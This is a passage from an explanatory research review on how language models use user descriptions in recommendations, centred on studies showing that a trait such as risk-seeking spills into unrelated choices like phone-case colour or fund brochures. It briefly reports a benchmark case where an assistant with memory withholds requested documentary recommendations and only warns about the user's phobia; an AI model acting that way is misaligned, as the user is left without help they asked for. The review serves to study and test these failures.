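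A new user can also say what they like. Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, asked 153 people to write a short description of the films they enjoy and to name five favourites. Google's PaLM, which predates the widespread use of ChatGPT-style assistants, then ranked films that the same people rated. The scores below are for 20 randomly selected films per person. They range from 0 to 1 and are higher when well-liked films are near the top.

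| Basis for the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.53 |
| Most popular first | 0.62 |
| Five favourite films | 0.64 |
| Written description | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.64 |

The descriptions worked as well as the favourites. People typically took 67 seconds to write the descriptions and 174 seconds to name five films. Using both gave no improvement over using one. The margin of error is about 0.03, so neither the descriptions nor the favourites were clearly better than ranking the most popular films first. This supports the view that a model's usual recommendations already suit many people fairly well. A current model might make better use of the descriptions.

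These descriptions were preference statements, such as liking comedies because they are fun to watch with friends. None of the new-user studies gave a model only a personality trait, so the value of doing so has to be estimated. Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between openness and a taste for sophisticated music, which means openness explains under 3% of the differences in that taste. The evidence from favourites and written descriptions suggests that one sentence about the music a user enjoys would help the model more than knowing their openness would. In their experiment, Matz and colleagues likewise found that past choices predicted unusual tastes better than psychological profiles did.

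In a simple, direct test, researchers could recruit people who have completed a Big Five questionnaire and ask a model to recommend albums to each of them four times: with no information, with their trait label, with one sentence about their taste, and with one album they like. The participants would then rate all the albums without knowing which request had produced them. Comparing the first two sets of ratings would show how much the label helps a new user. Repeating the third and fourth requests with the label added would show how much it still helps when the model also has information about the person's taste.

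## Does the description change only the choices it should?

A user who says "I like taking risks" has told a chatbot something about their taste in investments, and perhaps holidays, but nothing about what colour of phone case they would like. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a description changes only the choices it is relevant to. One question offers two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, one in vivid tangerine and one in muted pewter. Changing the user's description from cautious to risk-seeking can change which case a model picks. This is spillover, a change in a choice that the description has no bearing on.

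The spillover was large. In one test, eight large models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose between a plain and an attention-grabbing version of each of six things, such as a ringtone, a font and a phone wallpaper. Describing the user as risk-seeking raised the share of attention-grabbing choices by 63 to 100 percentage points over a baseline with no information about the user. After each model had answered seven ordinary shopping questions, the difference was still 45 to 93 points. The test covered only six choices, with ten conversations per condition, but differences this large are very unlikely to come from variation between reruns.

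Only some descriptions had this effect. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 rated on a seven-point scale which of two styles a user would want. They gave ratings outside the middle of the scale 99% of the time for a risk-seeking user and 12% of the time for a punctual or detail-oriented user.

The effect also didn't depend on the word "risk". Ren and colleagues invented a trait called DAX-7 and defined it only by examples, such as choosing variable outcomes over stable ones. In five smaller models, the invented trait shifted choices about style as much as the label "risk-seeking" did, while a meaningless code had about a sixth of the effect. This counts against the simplest version of the third view, in which a single word triggers the change. The models seem to respond to what the description means, but apply it to choices it shouldn't affect.

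### Could the spillover be a reasonable guess?

Risk-seeking people may prefer vivid colours, and a model that knows nothing else about a user could reasonably use even a weak link between a trait and a taste.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same kind of inference about prices. They assigned GPT-4o mini the role of a grocery customer and varied the price of a product. The higher the current price, the higher the price the model gave for the customer's last purchase. The two prices do rise together in real shops, so the inference was a problem only because the researchers wanted to measure the effect of changing the current price alone. Real people bought less as the price rose, but the simulated customers bought more at first and then less.

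A model could switch colours completely without overreacting to the description. If 56% of risk-seekers and 44% of cautious people preferred vivid colours, a model that had to pick one case for each user would be right most often if it gave every risk-seeker the tangerine case and every cautious user the pewter one.

The guess stops being reasonable once the user has ruled it out. The main experiment tests this by comparing three conditions, which differ in what the description says about colour:

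- **Unstated:** the description gives only the user's attitude to risk.
- **Stated:** it adds a preference, such as "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes."
- **Stated as absent:** it adds "The user has no consistent leaning in colour saturation."

A model can pass the second condition by picking the option that matches the stated preference. In the third, no option is correct in itself, so a model passes only if the user's attitude to risk doesn't affect which colour it picks.

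### Measuring the unwanted change and the wanted one

For each question, Ren and colleagues compared the model's choices for a risk-seeking user with its choices for a cautious one. Their measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability across the options:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{o}\left|P(o \mid \text{risk-seeking}) - P(o \mid \text{cautious})\right|$$

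If a model picks tangerine 80% of the time for the risk-seeking user and 30% of the time for the cautious one, it picks pewter 20% and 70% of the time, respectively. Each option's share differs by 0.5 between the two users, and the distance is half the sum of those differences, or 0.5. The distance runs from 0, when the user's attitude to risk makes no difference, to 1, when it reverses the choice completely. A case counted as shifting if the distance exceeded 0.15.

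A model that always picks pewter for both users scores a perfect 0, so it doesn't have to give a user with no colour preference each colour half the time.

A model that ignored the whole description would also score 0 on the colour questions, so the same models answered questions where the attitude to risk should matter. One question offers a choice between a variable and a stable sales region with the same expected volume. A description works selectively only if it changes this choice but not the choice of phone case.

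The main experiment tested five open models, each with 24 to 32 billion parameters, on 477 cases. Some cases paired risk with colour, and others paired patience (waiting for a larger reward or taking a smaller one now) with a taste for audible or near-silent products. The table shows how often the second choice in each pair shifted.

| Model | Preference stated | Stated as absent | Distinct questions that shifted when stated as absent |
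|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.7% | 76.3% | 34 of 40 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 1.7% | 60.4% | 30 of 40 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0% | 59.7% | 27 of 40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.6% | 52.0% | 23 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.3% | 37.7% | 20 of 40 |

A strongly stated preference cut the shifts to between 0 and 3.6% of cases, but when the user said they had no preference, shifts still occurred in 37.7 to 76.3% of cases. Saying this did reduce the average distance slightly, from between 0.53 and 0.74 when the preference was unstated to between 0.27 and 0.64. But where there was a clear shift both with the preference unstated and with the user saying they had none, it went the same way in 1,237 of 1,240 comparisons, so the original guess persisted despite the user's correction. The attitude to risk or patience still had its full effect on the choices it should affect.

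The 477 cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse only 40 questions about colour and sound, and many differ only in hidden values that never appear in the prompt. The last column therefore matters, and a second set of 160 new questions matters more. In that set, where a newer and smaller Qwen model replaced Qwen2.5, 51 to 81% of questions shifted when the preference was stated as absent, while at most one comparison in 320 shifted with a stated preference.

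Four of the models in the table were also told that the description was "directly relevant" to the question, which seems to invite them to use it. The results were similar without any added instruction, at 45 to 72% of cases. Saying that the user was "indifferent" between the two kinds of colour didn't solve the problem either.

The size of the problem depends on the subject. When the new questions offered a choice between equally vivid shades of red and blue, OLMo shifted on none of the 40 and Qwen3 on three, but Gemma shifted on 39. Some models may link risk with vividness in particular, while others may also link it with red or blue.

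Stating a preference for muted colours or quiet products also made some models less responsive to the trait that should have mattered. On the new questions, OLMo showed only 76.5% of the normal effect. A stated colour preference can therefore affect decisions about risk, as well as the reverse. Milder statements prevented fewer unwanted shifts. When the user only "somewhat" preferred vivid finishes or audible products, up to 13% of cases still shifted.

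### When an irrelevant detail decides an investment

The failure in the third condition does no harm if a user doesn't care about colour, because a tangerine phone case suits them as well as any other. It becomes a practical problem when the irrelevant feature belongs to an option that matters for other reasons, as in the investment experiment.

In each of 60 decisions, the models chose between two funds, one with more volatile returns. Each fund had a brochure described as vivid or muted in colour. According to the prompt, the colours were random and the user had no colour preference. Ren and colleagues then swapped the colours and left the funds' returns unchanged. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model chose the more volatile fund for a risk-seeking user than for a cautious one.

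| Model | Volatile fund has vivid brochure | Volatile fund has muted brochure | Difference | Correctly reported no colour preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 98.2 | 44.6 | 53.6 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.1 | 49.2 | 49.9 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.8 | 68.2 | 25.6 | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 98.4 | 1.6 | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 84.0 | 87.2 | −3.2 | 64.6% |
| Average | 95.0 | 69.5 | 25.5 | 86.4% |

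On average, the colours changed the estimated effect of the user's attitude to risk by 25.5 points, but they had a large effect on three models and almost none on the other two. For OLMo, moving the vivid brochure to the stable fund halved the effect of the description, probably because describing the user as willing to take risks made the model favour both the volatile fund and the vivid brochure, which were now different options.

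Averaging over both arrangements is the usual remedy for such a bias, but it only partly worked. In four of the five models, the averaged effect was still 12 to 28% smaller than when the brochures had no colours.

### Why a correct report doesn't protect the choice

Checking that a model can describe the user correctly does not rule out spillover. Qwen3 correctly reported that the user had no colour preference 97.5% of the time, yet the colours changed its results by almost 50 points. Mistral gave the least accurate reports but showed no such bias. The models also identified the more volatile fund 99% of the time, so they had not confused the funds.

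The 160 new questions, tested on five models, gave the same result on a larger scale. In 777 of the 800 combinations of model and question, the model reported the user's lack of preference with at least 90% accuracy. Its choice still shifted in 515 of those 777, about two thirds. This adds to the finding by Kantharuban and colleagues, who studied race, that a model's account of what influenced its answer can be wrong. Here, the choice often shifted even though the model's account of the user was right.

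Reporting a preference only requires finding the sentence in the description that states it, but choosing requires comparing the options with everything known about the user. To see where the unwanted influence enters, Ren and colleagues blocked attention between particular parts of the prompt. Attention is the mechanism through which a model's processing of one word draws on earlier words.

The spillover could happen by two routes. In the first, the sentence about having no colour preference picks up information from the sentence about risk. Blocking this route didn't reliably reduce the spillover. In the second, the question and its options draw directly on the sentence about risk. Blocking this route cut the average shift by 72.1 to 87.8%, depending on the model, and reports of the user's neutrality remained at least 97.7% accurate.

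The wanted effect, on choices about risk or patience, uses the same route, and blocking that route completely left only 3% of it. Blocking only the 20% of the model's attention components that contributed most reduced the average unwanted shift from 0.33 to 0.10, but also cut the wanted effect to 52% of its original size. No amount of blocking gave both low spillover and a strong wanted effect in all five models.

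A stated preference works in another way, by giving one option a large head start. If $\ell$ is a model's log-odds in favour of tangerine, the probability that it picks tangerine is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell}}$$

Suppose the description of risk pushes $\ell$ up by 2 for a risk-seeking user and down by 2 for a cautious one. If the user has no colour preference and $\ell$ starts at 0, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, a distance of 0.76. If the user strongly prefers muted colours, $\ell$ might start at −8. The same push then gives probabilities of about 0.2% and almost zero, a distance of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the choice. In the five models, a stated colour preference also weakened the push itself, reducing the difference in log-odds between the two users from 3–10 to less than 1. Saying that the user has no preference doesn't favour either option, so even a modest push can decide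 the answer.

### What carries over to recommendations

These experiments involve user simulation, in which a model predicts a described person's choices or chooses on their behalf. They resemble recommending more than most studies of assigned roles do, because the descriptions refer to "the user" and some prompts call the model "a personalized assistant". But these models had to pick one phone case, whereas a chatbot giving advice can show both or ask which colour the user likes.

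Letting the models answer that the user was indifferent reduced the spillover in most of the tests. However, it barely reduced Gemma's spillover on colour, and OLMo also lost most of the intended effect of risk. The forced-choice percentages therefore shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary recommendations. The no-preference condition was tested only on open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is unknown how often the leading chatbots would fail it.

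The possibility that a model applies a description to unrelated choices does carry over, and assistants provide examples. In *PersistBench* (2026), a chatbot's memory records that a user nearly drowned while scuba diving and now fears deep water. When the user asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration, the answer warns them about the phobia instead of recommending any. A short warning might be considerate, but the answer should still recommend documentaries. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that systems with memory retrieve facts about the user even when they are completely irrelevant to the request, and that the models then give these facts more attention than the request.

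Wang and colleagues measured irrelevant personalization in 13 models, partly with arithmetic and general-knowledge questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. When the models had personal information, their scores for avoiding irrelevant personalization were on average 45.9% worse. This was a stress test, in which the researchers reworded the questions in ways that might lead a model to personalize. Another model did part of the scoring.

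Ren and colleagues tested several instructions a user could give to prevent spillover, using GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 in 31 combinations of model, description and task. Telling the model not to let the description affect unrelated choices removed most of the spillover while keeping the wanted effect in only five combinations. Saying that the description applied only to risk or money, and that the user's other tastes were ordinary and understated, did so in 23. But this second instruction works by telling the model that the user has understated tastes, which is wrong for a user who likes bright colours or has no preference. In the conversations with shopping questions, a similar instruction kept the spillover negligible throughout in only three of eight models.

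### Checks for a test of recommendations

A tester first has to decide which requests the description is relevant to. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) grades a fact's relevance by whether users would think of it themselves. Someone ordering food would always remember being vegetarian and might remember liking Sichuan cuisine, but would have no reason to think of Sichuan cuisine when checking the weather. By the same reasoning, "I dislike risk" should be the main factor in recommending investments, may influence holiday recommendations, and has no obvious relevance to recommending a phone case.

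The simplest design crosses a relevant and an irrelevant description with a relevant and an unrelated request, and compares each result with the baseline for the same request:

| Description | "Which fund should I buy?" | "Which phone case should I buy?" |
|---|---|---|
| "I dislike risk" | Should change | Should stay the same |
| "I am punctual" | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |

The question about the phone case is a control, and "I am punctual" is a placebo, like "I am left-handed" in a request for films. If "I dislike risk" changes which phone case the model recommends but "I am punctual" does not, the model is probably applying the user's dislike of risk to a choice it should not affect.

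In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a control question. Its answer shouldn't change in reality, but the question should be sensitive to the kind of drift the tester is looking for. They had models play users who discussed a book or film with a chatbot that was either positive or negative about it. The chatbot's opinion can't change a user's race or political party, yet for most models the simulated users' answers to such questions differed between the two versions. In some models, answers to demographic questions hardly changed while other answers still drifted, so a poor control question can give false reassurance. A question about the capital of France would always pass, whereas one about phone-case colours could reveal a problem because models associate vivid colours with risk.

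If a control answer does change, the tester can add "I have no colour preference" and repeat the request. If the change then disappears, it may have been a reasonable guess about the user's preference, but a change that remains is harder to defend. Mentioning a factor can also make a model give it more weight than a real person would, as Gui and Toubia found with competing products, so the tester should also keep the results from the shorter prompt.

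Another good check is to swap an irrelevant feature between two options. For example, the tester could describe the cheaper hotel's lobby as brightly decorated and the more expensive hotel's lobby as plain, then exchange the descriptions. If the model then recommends a different hotel to a user who dislikes risk and has said that decor doesn't matter, the decor has affected the choice.

All these comparisons need repeated runs. Lin and colleagues use the same distance as Ren and colleagues, and point out that small samples inflate it because chance differences in either direction count as positive. If a model picks each phone case half the time regardless of the description, ten runs per version still give an average distance of about 0.18, which is above the 0.15 threshold. With 50 runs, the average is about 0.08. The main experiments on neutrality avoided this problem by reading exact probabilities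 from open models, but someone testing a commercial chatbot usually has to estimate them from its answers. Shuffling the version labels, as in the test for rerun variation, shows how large a distance chance alone would produce.

Asking the chatbot whether it understood that colour doesn't matter can show that it misread the prompt. The control question is still needed, because most of the models that failed the investment test would usually have answered this comprehension question correctly.
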